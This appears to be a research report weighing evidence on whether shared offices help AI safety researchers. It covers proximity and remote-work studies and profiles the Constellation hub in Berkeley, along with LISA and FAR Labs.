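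AI safety researchers mostly work on computers and can share code and results online, whereas a laboratory scientist may need a partner's instruments or samples. Being nearby should therefore help an AI safety team less once a project is under way. It may still help researchers find the right partner, because someone's interests, reliability and temperament are hard to judge in any field. Travel can provide some of the same help. *How do travel costs shape collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) found that when travel became cheaper, chemists did more high-quality and novel projects, and that strong scientists in weak local environments benefited most. This strengthens the case for trying visits before opening an office.

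The delay would probably be shorter in AI safety than the two years at Jussieu. Part of that time must have gone to running experiments and getting a paper into a journal, whereas teams at LASR Labs write a paper in 13 weeks. It is reasonable to expect some new projects within an office's first year. Partnerships across specialties may still take longer than a fellowship of a few months.

The small size of the field probably reduces the benefit to established researchers. Many of them read the same papers and attend the same events, so they resemble the Jussieu laboratories with similar topics, where Catalini detected little gain. In the Harvard study, people in the same clinical area gained most, but Harvard Medical School and its affiliated hospitals employ more than 11,000 faculty, so two neurologists there can easily be strangers. Two established researchers in the same branch of AI safety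 are less likely to be strangers. Newcomers and people from neighbouring fields, such as security or public policy, have more to gain from an introduction.

The coworking results apply best to the sharing of practical knowledge. A small safety organization choosing software to run its experiments faces much the same problem as a start-up choosing an analytics tool, and a researcher two doors away may have tried some of the options. This supports the LISA founders' case for having technical help nearby. But the start-up data end in January 2017, and AI coding assistants can now answer many such questions, so neighbours are probably less useful for routine technical help than they were then. They can still share what nobody has written down, such as why their team abandoned a method last month.

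## Comparing a shared office with remote work

A researcher can sit in a hub every day and still work remotely from their own team. Someone employed by a nonprofit in Boston who takes a desk at LISA would eat lunch with people from other organizations and meet their own colleagues by video call. The comparison therefore involves both the researcher's distance from their team and their distance from the rest of the field.

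| Arrangement | Contact with own team | Contact with other organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Fully remote | Calls and messages | Conferences and online forums |
| Hybrid | In person on some days each week | Little, unless the employer's office is in a hub |
| Remote with periodic visits | In person for perhaps a week each quarter | In person during visits, if the team meets at a hub |
| Daily presence in a hub, team elsewhere | Calls and messages | In person every day |
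| Daily presence in a hub, with the team | In person every day | In person every day |

Most research on remote work is about working away from one's own team. It can help an organization decide whether to bring its staff together, but it is weak evidence for giving a remote employee a desk among people from other organizations.

### Finding partners

Sharing a building at Jussieu, or a room for one evening at Harvard, made people more likely to start working together. Remote work seems to have the opposite effect inside companies. Yang and colleagues studied Microsoft's shift to remote work in 2020. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) cites their study as evidence that remote work splits a company's communication into silos, groups that have little contact with one another. But the shift happened during the first months of a pandemic, and less contact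 between groups doesn't necessarily make their work worse.

Scientific collaborations between institutions became more common after the pandemic. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, studied 1.6 million preprints by 1.2 million authors. The share of collaborations that crossed institutions fell from 2015 to 2021 and then rose markedly, and the average distance between co-authors grew faster than before. This fits the Microsoft result, since video calls help people who already know of each other more than they help strangers.

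Venturini and colleagues also found that after 2020, preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 received fewer citations in their first year. They suspect that researchers missed out on unplanned in-person conversations. Their evidence is a trend over time, and much else changed in those years. Lingfei Wu, who has studied remote collaboration, told Physics World that the result surprised him because remote teams had historically produced work with more impact but less innovation.

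### Early ideas

Wu's view comes from a much larger study, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), in which Lin, Frey and Wu analysed 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020 and 4 million patents filed between 1976 and 2020. They called a team onsite if all its members were in one city and remote otherwise. They then compared how often each kind of team produced disruptive work, which they identified from citations in later papers and patents.

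Suppose ten later papers cite a particular paper. Six of them cite nothing from its reference list, and four cite something from the list as well. Another 30 papers cite something from the list but not the paper itself. The paper's disruption score is 6 minus 4, divided by all 40 papers, which is 0.05. In general:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, nⱼ the number that cite both the paper and its references, and nₖ the number that cite only the references. The score is near 1 when later papers cite the paper but not its references, and near −1 when they nearly always cite both. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 human genome paper scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6%.

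Among onsite teams, 28% of papers had a score above zero, compared with 22% among teams whose members were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the figures were 67% and 55%. Most of these differences disappeared when Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size, and the authors' experience and identity. The adjusted figures were 20.4% and 19.5% for papers, and 58.2% and 56.5% for patents. A difference of about one percentage point may matter across millions of papers, but it is too small to determine where one researcher should live.

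Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 statements in which authors declared their contributions. When the same scientists moved from onsite to remote teams, the chance that they helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance that they performed experiments barely changed. Pairs who had worked together both onsite and remotely were also less likely to conceive a project jointly when remote, by about five percentage points before adjustment and two afterwards.

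The gap between onsite and remote teams was widest when one author had far more citations than the other. In onsite teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of both helping to conceive the research, however famous either of them was. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for two equally cited authors but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that onsite teams may include more students working with their advisers, which could explain part of the gap.

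### Problems with the disruption score

Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, so more papers now cite at least one of a given paper's references. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) explains that this raises nₖ, which appears only in the denominator, and so pushes scores towards zero. In the example above, if 90 papers instead of 30 cited only the references, the score would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 even though citations of the paper itself had not changed.

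This does limited damage to Lin and colleagues' main result, because they counted scores above zero and nₖ cannot change a score's sign. Longer reference lists could still matter indirectly, by making anyone who cites the paper more likely to cite one of its references too.

Missing data is another problem. According to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), a paper with no recorded references receives the maximum score by definition, even if the database has lost its reference list. *Dimensions* (2023), which describes a large-scale attempt to calculate the scores, counts 13 million publications with no references in one database. Such gaps are more common in older records, and older papers more often came from onsite teams, so poor records could explain some of the raw difference between 28% and 22%. Adjusting for period should remove part of that error.

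Lin and colleagues used only journal articles, a practice that *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) recommends because books, theses and conference papers follow different citation habits. They also measured how often teams introduced a new scientific concept, which doesn't depend on the score. Onsite teams did so in 0.40% of their papers and remote teams in 0.32%. An expert who commented for Science Media Centre España doubted that huge collections of publications of uneven quality could reveal much about breakthroughs, but considered face-to-face meetings vital to science.

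### Whether better tools have removed the penalty

Lin's co-author Carl Benedikt Frey also worked on *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), which reached a different conclusion about recent years. The paper examined nearly 13 million research teams from 1961 to 2020. It counted a team as distributed if at least one author listed a different institution from the others, and its work as disruptive if the team's average score was in the top 10%. About 11% of teams in one institution met this standard, and distributed teams were two percentage points less likely to do so. When the same group of authors went from one institution to several, the average drop was 0.6 points.

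The penalty lasted until about 2010. During the 2010s the estimated effect of distance turned slightly positive but was not distinguishable from zero, and after 2015 it was positive and significant. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to tools such as Zoom, Slack and shared online documents. In their test of this explanation, distance did less harm when team members worked in countries with more broadband connections, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, and countries with good broadband differ in many other ways. The University of Oxford announced the paper under the title *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, which describes only the years after 2015.

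Lin and colleagues split their data at 2000 and found a penalty for distance in both periods. For papers, the adjusted penalty fell from about 1.3 percentage points before 2000 to 0.8 afterwards. The second figure averages two decades, so it could hide a reversal after 2010. For patents, the penalty did not shrink. It is therefore reasonable to believe that distance now harms scientific papers less than it used to, but not yet that it helps them.

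Neither dataset shows whether researchers share an office. Chen and colleagues would count two LISA residents who list different universities as distributed, even if they worked side by side. Lin and colleagues would call them remote if one university was in London and the other in Oxford. These studies are evidence about geography and employers, and a hub's effect could be larger or smaller.

Experiments on conversation avoid some of these problems. Melanie Brucks of Columbia University and Jonathan Levav of Stanford University recruited 1,490 people at a telecommunications company's sites in five countries, according to Nature Asia. They paired people at random, some face to face and some on a video call, and asked each pair to invent product ideas and submit one. The pairs who met in person had more ideas and more creative ones. The video pairs were no worse at choosing between ideas,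 and the ideas the two groups submitted were of similar quality, as Scientific American reported. Meeting in person therefore helps less if a team needs only one good project.

According to *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation* (Horvát and Uzzi, 2022), Brucks and Levav think that video screens limit how much information teammates can share. Brucks told Medical Xpress that people are most creative when they are unfocused, and she recommended switching the camera off while thinking up ideas. She and Levav excluded the results from engineers in Poland, who met in a hotel and focused more on the coffee and biscuits than on the task.

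CORDIS reports that Brucks doubts the effect will fade as people get used to video calls, because it appeared among employees doing realistic work. This may be compatible with the reversal after 2010, since brainstorming is only a small part of the months a paper takes. A distributed team can think up its project at a conference and do the rest online, so its papers may improve even if video remains a poor way to brainstorm. If so, such a team needs some time together in person but has little reason to share an office all year.

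### Training junior staff

The evidence that daily contact helps is strongest for people who are still learning. Emanuel and colleagues followed software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat in one building while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. Whether a team was split often depended on whether there was a free desk near it when somebody new joined. This difference disappeared when the offices closed in 2020, so the researchers could compare how each group's work changed.

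Colleagues must review engineers' code at the company before it goes live. Before the offices closed, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments on each piece of code than those on split teams. Emanuel and colleagues compared how feedback changed for the two groups when the offices closed, and estimate that sitting together increased it by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments. They hired outside engineers to rate a sample of comments and used the ratings to train an algorithm. Comments the algorithm classified as helpful, well explained or likely to change the code fell by more than 20%, so the lost feedback was not mostly trivial.

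Young engineers and recent hires lost the most feedback, while engineers who were neither showed no detectable loss. Women lost 3.7 comments per piece of code, compared with 1.0 for men, partly because they asked fewer people for feedback when they could not ask in person.

Engineers seem to have learned from the extra feedback. After the company required three days a week in the office, engineers whose teammates were all local introduced serious bugs at a rate 1.4 percentage points lower than engineers on distributed teams, from an average of about 3.5%. The improvement was nearly twice as large among new hires. Engineers who had sat with their teams before the pandemic also wrote better code during the closures than those who had not, even though everyone was then at home and received similar feedback. The data on code quality begin only after the offices closed, so this last comparison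 assumes the two groups were similar at the start.

This took up experienced engineers' time. Before the closures, those who sat with their teams finished 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams, when the company average was about two. The difference disappeared when everyone worked from home. After the three-day rule took effect, engineers on local teams wrote 11.7% fewer programs overall than those on distributed teams, and the drop was concentrated among experienced engineers. When Emanuel and colleagues presented their findings at the company, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

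Much of the analysis sets a low bar for "experienced": more than 16 months at the company, or an age of at least 29. A researcher with 15 years' experience might lose more time to juniors or be better at protecting it.

These results come from the retailer's engineers, who worked on the same code as their teammates and had to review one another's changes. Residents at neighboring desks in a hub work for different employers and have no such duty. A remote junior who joins a hub may get friendly advice, whereas the engineers got regular, detailed criticism of everything they wrote. A hub can get closer to that by pairing newcomers with people who agree to review their work every week.

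Working ten minutes apart reduced feedback as much as working several states apart. Having even one teammate in another building reduced feedback between people who still sat together by 14.5%, because the team moved its meetings online so that everybody could take part. An organization with five people in a hub and one abroad may therefore benefit less from the hub than it expects. It could hold some conversations in person and send the absent colleague notes, though this would put the colleague at a disadvantage.

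Better training also makes people easier to hire away. During the closures, 1.2% of engineers who had sat with their teams left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of those from split teams. This might lead an employer to train people less, but a funder of AI safety can worry less about it, since a researcher trained at one safety organization who moves to another remains in the field.

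### Focused work and keeping staff

People who already know what to do often lose little by working apart. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency, let staff work from home and their performance rose by 13%, partly because they took fewer breaks and sick days. The work was routine and required few new ideas from colleagues. But the retailer's experienced engineers also produced more when they worked apart, which suggests that some skilled work benefits from quiet too.

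The company behind that experiment, now called Trip.com, later ran a randomized trial of hybrid work with 1,612 engineers and marketing and finance employees (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2023, *How hybrid working from home works out*). For six months, employees born on odd dates could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those born on even dates came in every day. Birthdays are unrelated to ability or commuting time, so later differences between the groups are good evidence of the policy's effect.

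In a trial of hybrid work, resignations fell by a third in the hybrid group, most clearly among women, non-managers and people with long commutes, according to Stanford University's *Hybrid work is a win-win-win for companies, workers* (2024). Performance reviews were no worse. Promotion rates were also similar over the two years after the trial, according to the British Psychological Society. Hybrid employees worked about 80 minutes less on their days at home but about 30 minutes more on other days, including weekends, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal. They also sent more messages and made more group video calls, even when in the office.

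The trial compared three days in the office with five, so it cannot justify closing an office. Everyone in the trial still met on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays, which probably mattered. The American retailer let people choose their days. Under its three-day rule, engineers with local teammates came in on 41% of weekdays and found about 64% of their team there, so on an average weekday they were with roughly a quarter of their teammates. Under an earlier rule that encouraged two days, people came in 0.6 days a week, and Emanuel and colleagues found no clear change in those people's work.

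A hub that wants contact between residents could copy the Chinese schedule by agreeing on common office days with its member organizations. Requiring daily attendance would be harder to defend, because a small organization could lose more if an experienced researcher left over a long commute than it would gain from two days a week of lunches together.

### Remote and in-person safety programmes

Training programmes also choose between remote and in-person work. Kairos's SPAR programme and AI Safety Camp organize part-time online research projects, each with a mentor or project leader. MATS brings researchers to Berkeley or London to work full time near one another and often near their mentors. Because MATS asks people to leave a job or course for months, its participants are likely to be further along and more committed than those who join a part-time project from home.

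Counting how many alumni later find safety jobs would therefore be a poor way to compare in-person and remote programmes. Suppose 36 of an in-person programme's 60 participants find jobs (60%), while 20 of a remote programme's 200 participants do (10%). Now suppose that 27 of the 36 would have found such jobs anyway, because the programme chose strong applicants, but only eight of the 20 would have. The in-person programme has then added nine people to the field and the remote one has added 12. These invented numbers show how a selection effect can reverse the apparent result.

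In this example, the in-person programme still changes the careers of a larger share of its participants, 15% against 6%. It is the better use of money only if it costs less than two and a half times as much per person, and travel, housing and stipends could easily push the cost past that. To compare the two, a funder could ask both programmes to admit some borderline applicants by lottery and follow everyone who applied, including those who lost.

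Remote programmes also reach people who cannot move because of family or visas, and people who could not afford the rent in Berkeley or London without a stipend. These people would usually have no project otherwise, so a remote programme can be worthwhile even if it is not as good as an in-person one.

A post on an online forum such as LessWrong can stay available for years, and someone in a country with no AI safety office may find a mistake in it. Neither kind of programme provides this; an argument over lunch, for example, reaches only a few people and leaves no record. But forum users choose what to comment on, so a newcomer's first post may get no reply, and researchers can't discuss sensitive results there.

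Offices may add to written discussion as well as compete with it. At the retailer, engineers who lost contact with their teammates also wrote to them less and asked fewer follow-up questions. An operator could encourage residents to publish the useful parts of their conversations, which would give people in other cities some of the benefit.

### A junior researcher without collaborators

Suppose a recent graduate has finished an introductory course and has no mentor. She can take a free desk in a hub, join a remote project with a weekly call, or apply for an in-person programme where a mentor is in the building three days a week. The in-person programme is the best choice if she gets in and can move. It offers the kind of feedback that helped the retailer's junior engineers, a mentor who has agreed to teach her, and the chance to meet future collaborators.

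If she doesn't get in, the remote project is probably a better start than the free desk. The desk would put her near people in the field, but nobody at the hub would be responsible for reading her work, whereas the project gives her a mentor who is. She should ask how often the mentor comments on drafts and code, and whether another participant will also review her work. A fixed schedule also helps people who hesitate to ask for feedback online.

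Starting with the remote project also makes better use of her savings. Suppose she has saved $18,000 and would spend $3,000 a month near the hub or $1,500 at home. If she moved immediately, she could afford six months near the hub, but she might not find a mentor in that time. If she first spent three months at home on the remote project, she would use $4,500 and could still afford four and a half months near the hub. She would arrive with finished work to show people and a mentor who could introduce her to them.

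She should change the order if a capable resident promises to supervise her in person, since she would have a mentor from her first day. The promise should name particular days, because they won't meet if he comes in on Tuesdays and Thursdays and she works from home on those days.

### A senior researcher with a distributed team

Suppose an experienced researcher leads a team of six spread across five cities. They have worked together for years, and she is considering bringing everyone to a hub for one week each quarter. Established partners can usually keep working together at a distance, as the separated laboratories at Jussieu did. Her team would gain most from meeting when it chooses projects, because conceiving research and thinking up ideas seem to suffer most from distance.

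No study described here tested visits of one week a quarter, so she has to estimate whether they are worth the time. If each of the six people works 230 days a year, the team has 1,380 working days a year. Suppose each person loses two working days to travel and recovery per visit. Four visits would then take 48 working days, or 3.5% of the total. This doesn't include fares, hotels or time away from families.

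If the team completes four projects a year, each takes an average of 345 working days. The visits would save at least as much time as they take if they led the team to drop one bad project with about 14% of its work left, or to avoid starting it. That seems achievable for a team that finds it hard to be blunt on video calls. A team that already criticises its plans well in writing has less to gain, and might do better with two visits a year.

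The team could lose more time if everyone moved to the hub permanently. If daily contact reduced its output by 11.7%, as it did at the retailer, the team would lose the equivalent of about 160 working days a year. The retailer got better-trained junior staff in return, but her team has no junior staff. The retailer's figure may not apply to research, but it is a reason to doubt that a senior team would do more just by sharing a room every day. Working apart some of the time may also help the team's members keep a wider range of ideas.

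All six people should come on each visit, since one absence could move the meetings back to video. They should spend the first days on decisions they have found hard to make remotely, such as which project to stop, and leave coding and writing for home. The hub is worth paying for only if they also use it to meet other residents, and they could reasonably set aside two days for prearranged meetings with people whose work is relevant to theirs. Otherwise, a rented house in the cheapest of their five cities would be enough.

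She could plan projects in person in two quarters and by video in the other two, then ask an outside researcher to judge the four plans without knowing which ones the team made in person. Four plans are too few to detect a small benefit, but a small benefit would not justify flying six people to a meeting every quarter.

Her answer should change if she hires two graduates. The retailer hired older engineers while its offices were closed, presumably because they needed less training, and a distributed team may feel the same pressure to avoid hiring juniors. If she wants to train the graduates, one experienced team member should work beside them for their first several months and take on fewer projects during that time. A hub would suit this because the graduates could also meet people outside a team of eight.

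## Bringing many organizations under one roof: Constellation in Berkeley

More than 25 organizations work at Constellation, which occupies seven floors in downtown Berkeley. If sharing a building helps AI safety researchers, the benefit should be easiest to see there. Constellation is also older than FAR Labs and LISA, so the people who passed through it have had longer to produce results.

### From Redwood's office to an independent institute

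Redwood Research created Constellation. In an early hiring post, Redwood described it as a place where longtermist organizations, which give great weight to the distant future, could share knowledge and work together. People from Open Philanthropy and two safety research organizations, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), often worked there. Redwood gave no opening date, but the post appears to be from late 2021, so Constellation probably opened within months of the Lightcone Offices.

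Constellation separated from Redwood in stages. Open Philanthropy's announcement of a June 2023 grant for the office still described Constellation as a Redwood project. Cause IQ, which compiles records on American charities, lists 2023 as the year a separate legal entity was formed, and Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc* dates the entity's tax exemption to January 2024.

Pay records help narrow this down. Nate Thomas, who co-founded Redwood and ran it for two years, became Constellation's chief executive. Lucido Data's summary of the tax filings, *Constellation Research Center Inc*, shows that the new entity paid him about a third as much in 2023 as in 2024. If his salary stayed roughly the same, the entity started paying him around September 2023.

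The two organizations stayed close. Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, a staff profile from 2024, lists him as chair of Redwood's board while he was running Constellation. He no longer runs Constellation, which by the summer of 2026 had an interim chief executive and was searching for a new one. A funder therefore can't assume that the people responsible for its early record will run it in future.

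The office covered about 30,000 square feet (2,800 square metres) in 2023. One version of a job notice listed four floors, and a later version listed five. Constellation's *Director of Business Operations*, a 2026 notice, gives 60,000 square feet, and the institute now counts seven floors. The space has doubled since 2023, but the number of organizations has risen only from roughly 20 to a little over 25, so most of the growth probably came from larger organizations, fellows and visitors.

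Constellation's job notices give different attendance figures. *Senior Business Operations Generalist*, from spring 2026, gives over 250 people a week. *Director of Business Operations* (2026), an April version of the other notice, gives 250 people a day, plus a wider network of 600.

A drawback of Constellation's size is that most pairs of organizations are probably too far apart to learn from one another the way the start-ups studied by Roche and colleagues did, which was within about 20 metres. If the 60,000 square feet are spread evenly over seven floors, each floor is about the size of a square with 28-metre sides. Most pairs therefore depend on shared meals, talks and introductions.

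### Who meets there and what they gain

Constellation has not published a full list of tenants with dates, but its programme pages name many of the people involved. The 2026 page for its *Astra Fellowship*, a mentored research programme, lists 11 mentors for technical projects. Five work at Redwood, two at Truthful AI (another safety nonprofit), two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The list indicates who is in Constellation's network, but a mentor's employer doesn't necessarily have desks in the building.

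The nonprofits probably take part mainly to recruit. A small organization that mentors a fellow for five months sees far more of that person's work than it could in an interview. The mentors from OpenAI and Anthropic take part through their own companies' fellowships, which Constellation's research managers also support. The companies get help with training, and the fellows can talk to people who don't work for their sponsor.

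Contact can also affect how company researchers think. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a testimonial for Constellation that conversations there were essential to forming his views on which AI threats matter and which research to prioritise. He didn't say which views changed, but his account should matter more to a funder than praise for the atmosphere, because someone in his position can act on those views inside a leading AI company.

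Constellation gives university researchers colleagues who share their unusual interest. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Constellation that it was the only place where he had felt part of a very able team doing meaningful work. The briefings for senior decision-makers let researchers explain their findings to people who could use them. Martin Soto, a former Astra fellow, went on to work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

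Funders are unusually well represented at Constellation. Of the 34 mentors it lists for Astra's strategy and governance stream, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, Constellation's main funder. Fellows can learn directly what a large grantmaker wants to fund, and its staff can watch possible grantees work for months. A researcher in another city would struggle to get the same access, however good their proposal.

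### The programmes in 2026

Constellation runs four residential programmes as well as talks and workshops. It also hosts selected people and teams outside these programmes.

| Programme | Length | What participants receive | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra Fellowship | Five months | $8,400 a month, a mentor and a computing budget for technical fellows | People entering AI safety or changing roles | Research, then a job or a new organization |
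| Visiting Fellowship | Three to six months | Housing, travel and meals, but no stipend | People already working full time on AI safety | Progress on their own work and a wider network |
| Generator Residency | Three months | $6,000 a month, housing and travel | 27 people in the first cohort, summer 2026 | Training people to run projects and organizations |
| Founders Residency, formerly the Incubator | Six months | Desks, advice and introductions, but no funding | Three to six founding teams | Turning a tested plan into an organization |
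| Seminars and workshops | Weekly talks; workshops of a day or more | Varies with the event | Residents and invited guests | Exchange of research and policy ideas |

Astra is the most expensive of these per person. Each fellow receives $42,000 for five months, and technical fellows can also use about $75,000 worth of computing. Fellows have weekly meetings with a mentor and with a research manager, which provide regular criticism that a free desk in a hub does not. The current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

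The first cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, had less support. Constellation offered housing and local transport, and a separate charity agreed to give participants $15,000 for ten weeks of research. USC Viterbi's *\[PhD\] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), a university notice, announced the second cohort nearly two years later, so almost everything known about alumni careers comes from a programme about half as long as today's.

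Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* suits people who already have a project and a salary. Constellation expects fellows to spend at least three days a week in the building and limits them to six months in any two years, so no one can use the programme as a permanent free desk. A new group arrives every quarter, so residents regularly meet people from elsewhere.

Constellation runs the Generator Residency with Kairos for "generalists", who manage, recruit, raise money or organize events instead of doing research. *What 27 AI Safety Generalists Are Building This Summer* (2026) describes their projects. One pair organized a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety, and another resident interviewed managers in the field and designed a training course for them. Bryan Sukidi built a directory that lets organizations share information about applicants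 who consent. If they work, these projects could help people who never visit Berkeley.

The founders' programme changed most in 2026. The old Incubator lasted four months and accepted people who had not yet chosen an idea. Constellation asked them to spend two days a week in the office, and early in the year it described the programme as providing four months of funding. Founders must now have tested their plan before joining and must attend three days a week, and they usually have to bring their own money. Each organization can have up to four people in the building. The next cohort is due to run from 11 January to 2 July 2027.

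Constellation argues that founders at this stage lack suitable people and candid feedback more than they lack money. It can introduce teams to funders that make grants of $250,000 or more, but it offers no fiscal sponsorship or back-office help, so a founder without a legal entity would have to arrange those services elsewhere. The programme is therefore narrower than typical incubation, which includes administrative help.

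Constellation's events range from weekly talks to gatherings for particular audiences. In August 2024, it held a policy workshop over several days, where participants discussed one another's memos. In November 2025, it held a one-day workshop for people working in industry. Holding events in the office rather than a hired hall makes it easier for residents to attend and for guests to stay for lunch.

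### Cases in which contact led to something

The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI development could lead to either catastrophe or a safer outcome. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean told Constellation that they first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra and that the three began the scenario during the programme. They then helped found the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI.

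Their account is good evidence that the fellowship started the partnership, since two of the people involved say so and identify the project. It is weaker evidence that sharing a building mattered, because Astra deliberately matched fellows with mentors, and an online programme could have done the same. The three might also have found each other without Astra, because few people were writing detailed AI forecasts. Even so, daily contact may have helped them turn a conversation into a long joint project.

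The organization they founded has since become part of the network, and Lifland and Dean now mentor Astra fellows themselves. In the summer of 2026, two Generator residents helped the AI Futures Project launch its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by checking the text and some of the modelling. A fellowship can produce an organization that trains later fellows, which a count of jobs at the end of each cohort would miss.

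Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately after. He said the fellowship led directly to his job, which is plausible because METR had months to judge his work. But METR might have filled the post anyway. If it would have hired somebody almost as good, the fellowship's benefit was the difference between the two candidates plus the value of whatever the other person did instead.

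Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood during Astra, then joined Redwood, where he now leads a team. A discussion under Constellation's announcement of the first Astra cohort listed Shlegeris and three others as mentors in both Astra and MATS at about the same time. Bhatt might therefore have met Shlegeris through MATS without Constellation, although MATS might not have accepted him.

There is weaker evidence for Constellation's claim that some papers exist only because their authors met there. Constellation lists four featured publications, including one on how language models can pass traits to one another through seemingly unrelated data, but it doesn't identify which papers began with a meeting in the building. To support the claim, it could publish a short history of each paper, including its authors' accounts of when they met and whether they could have met another way.

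### Is it the strongest network?

Constellation has described itself in job notices as the "strongest and highest-output network of AI safety researchers in the world". Its profile on the nonprofit jobs website Idealist, *Constellation Research Center*, describes it more mildly as one of the most impactful and high-output networks. The milder claim is easy to believe given the people and organizations involved, but supporting the stronger one would require comparing Constellation with every serious rival.

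Constellation probably brings together more independent AI safety organizations than any other office. Its reported attendance is several times the membership of FAR Labs and well above the capacity LISA planned for. Bhatt says it has the highest density of AI safety talent in the world, but he works for the organization that created the office. A large AI company might have more safety researchers on one site, though they would share an employer.

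Press coverage also suggests that Constellation is prominent, though the article discussed here is weaker evidence of its effect. *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad* (2026), which the Spanish technology site Xataka based on a *Wall Street Journal* report, calls the building the nerve centre of a network that has influenced Anthropic's culture and public debate about regulation. Much of the influence it describes comes from the wider effective altruism movement and from people who were prominent long before the office existed.

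High output is harder to show. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, at organizations including METR, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Constellation chose these fellows from a pool of applicants and hasn't reported what happened to the applicants it nearly accepted, so it's unclear how many of the fellows would have found such jobs anyway.

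The selection effect is even larger for the network as a whole, because experienced researchers bring their reputations, mentors and grants with them. A list of excellent papers by residents would look impressive even if they would have written the same papers in another building. Waldinger's results from Germany are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Constellation's argument for being in Berkeley is more modest and more plausible. Constellation compares Berkeley with Silicon Valley, where engineers, investors and companies attracted others like them, and argues that a new safety organization can find staff and funders more easily inside such a cluster. The experiments on search costs give this some support. Constellation also expects most teams in its Founders Residency to move into their own space after six months, which fits the evidence from Jussieu that proximity helps people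 begin partnerships more than continue them.

### Depending on one building

Housing many organizations together makes introductions easy, but it also leaves the field vulnerable if that one site fails. If Constellation closed, more than 25 organizations would need somewhere to work, and FAR Labs is far too small to absorb them. Most could rent commercial desks within weeks, but they would have more trouble replacing the lunches and talks where their staff meet people from other organizations.

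Established partners would probably lose little at first, since they can arrange calls. The loss would fall on newcomers and on partnerships that had not yet begun, so it would barely show in the first year's publications. A funder who looked only at those papers might wrongly conclude that the field had never needed the office.

Several training programs would also stop at the same time. Astra, the Visiting Fellowship, the Generator Residency and the Founders Residency all use the Berkeley site, and Constellation's staff also support the OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships. Astra fellows based in Britain can work from LISA, which provides a small backup, but this would not help a fellow whose housing and mentor are in Berkeley.

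Constellation could close for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work done there, such as a fire, a lease dispute or a change of priorities at Coefficient Giving. The search for a chief executive adds some uncertainty, since a new leader may want a different mix of tenants and programmes. Member organizations could reduce their risk by asking how much notice they would receive and by keeping enough money to rent space for a few months.

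Exclusion is a different problem because it can keep out one person while everyone else stays. If a member organization hires a researcher whom Constellation will not admit, she can still work from home, but she misses casual access to possible employers, mentors and grantmakers on several floors. Her colleagues may also lose something, as the retailer's engineers did when one teammate sat in another building.

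A researcher who loses access to Constellation has only much smaller hubs to turn to in Berkeley, so its decisions about access matter more than an ordinary landlord's. This gives Constellation influence over research even though it does not set anyone's agenda. A researcher who fears losing access may hesitate to criticise Constellation, its funder or a powerful tenant, and outsiders could not know what she had held back.

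Splitting the network between two buildings would reduce these risks, but it would also reduce contact between organizations. Twenty-five organizations in one building form 300 pairs that could meet without travelling. If 12 were in one building and 13 in another, only 144 pairs could do so. Two sites ten minutes' walk apart, with different operators and a weekly lunch open to both, could make up for many of the lost introductions, and the field would still have one site if the other closed.

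## Housing young organizations: LISA and FAR Labs

LISA and FAR Labs set out to help organizations at an earlier stage than the teams in Constellation's Founders Residency. In *What's New at FAR.AI*, an update from around the end of 2023, FAR AI described the goal of FAR Labs as incubating and accelerating early-stage organizations and research agendas. How much an office can help with this depends on what a new organization lacks.

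### What a new organization needs

A young organization's first problem is usually finding a legal entity that can receive its grants, since setting up a charity is slow. LISA itself had been open for 16 months when it became a registered charity.

Fiscal sponsorship fills this gap. The sponsoring charity holds the grant, pays the project's bills and often employs its staff. The founders direct the research, but the sponsor is legally responsible for the money and can refuse to spend it on anything outside its own charitable purposes. Sponsors usually charge for this. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) gives greater autonomy, lower costs and better-suited governance as the organization's reasons for planning to leave its sponsor.

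A young organization also has to employ people. An employer of record can help by legally employing staff on its behalf and handling their pay and taxes. Visas are harder to delegate because a work visa normally depends on an employer's sponsorship, but an office operator can explain the process and help a newcomer find a flat.

Founders also have to guess how many desks they will need. Apollo Research (2024) reported growing from seven full-time staff to 15 in about eight months. An office for seven would soon have been too small, and one for 15 would have been half empty at first. An operator can spread that risk across many tenants and add desks a few at a time.

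An office full of trainees makes it easier for a young organization to find its first hires, but doesn't help it pay them. Apollo lost some candidates to industry because it couldn't match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly enough.

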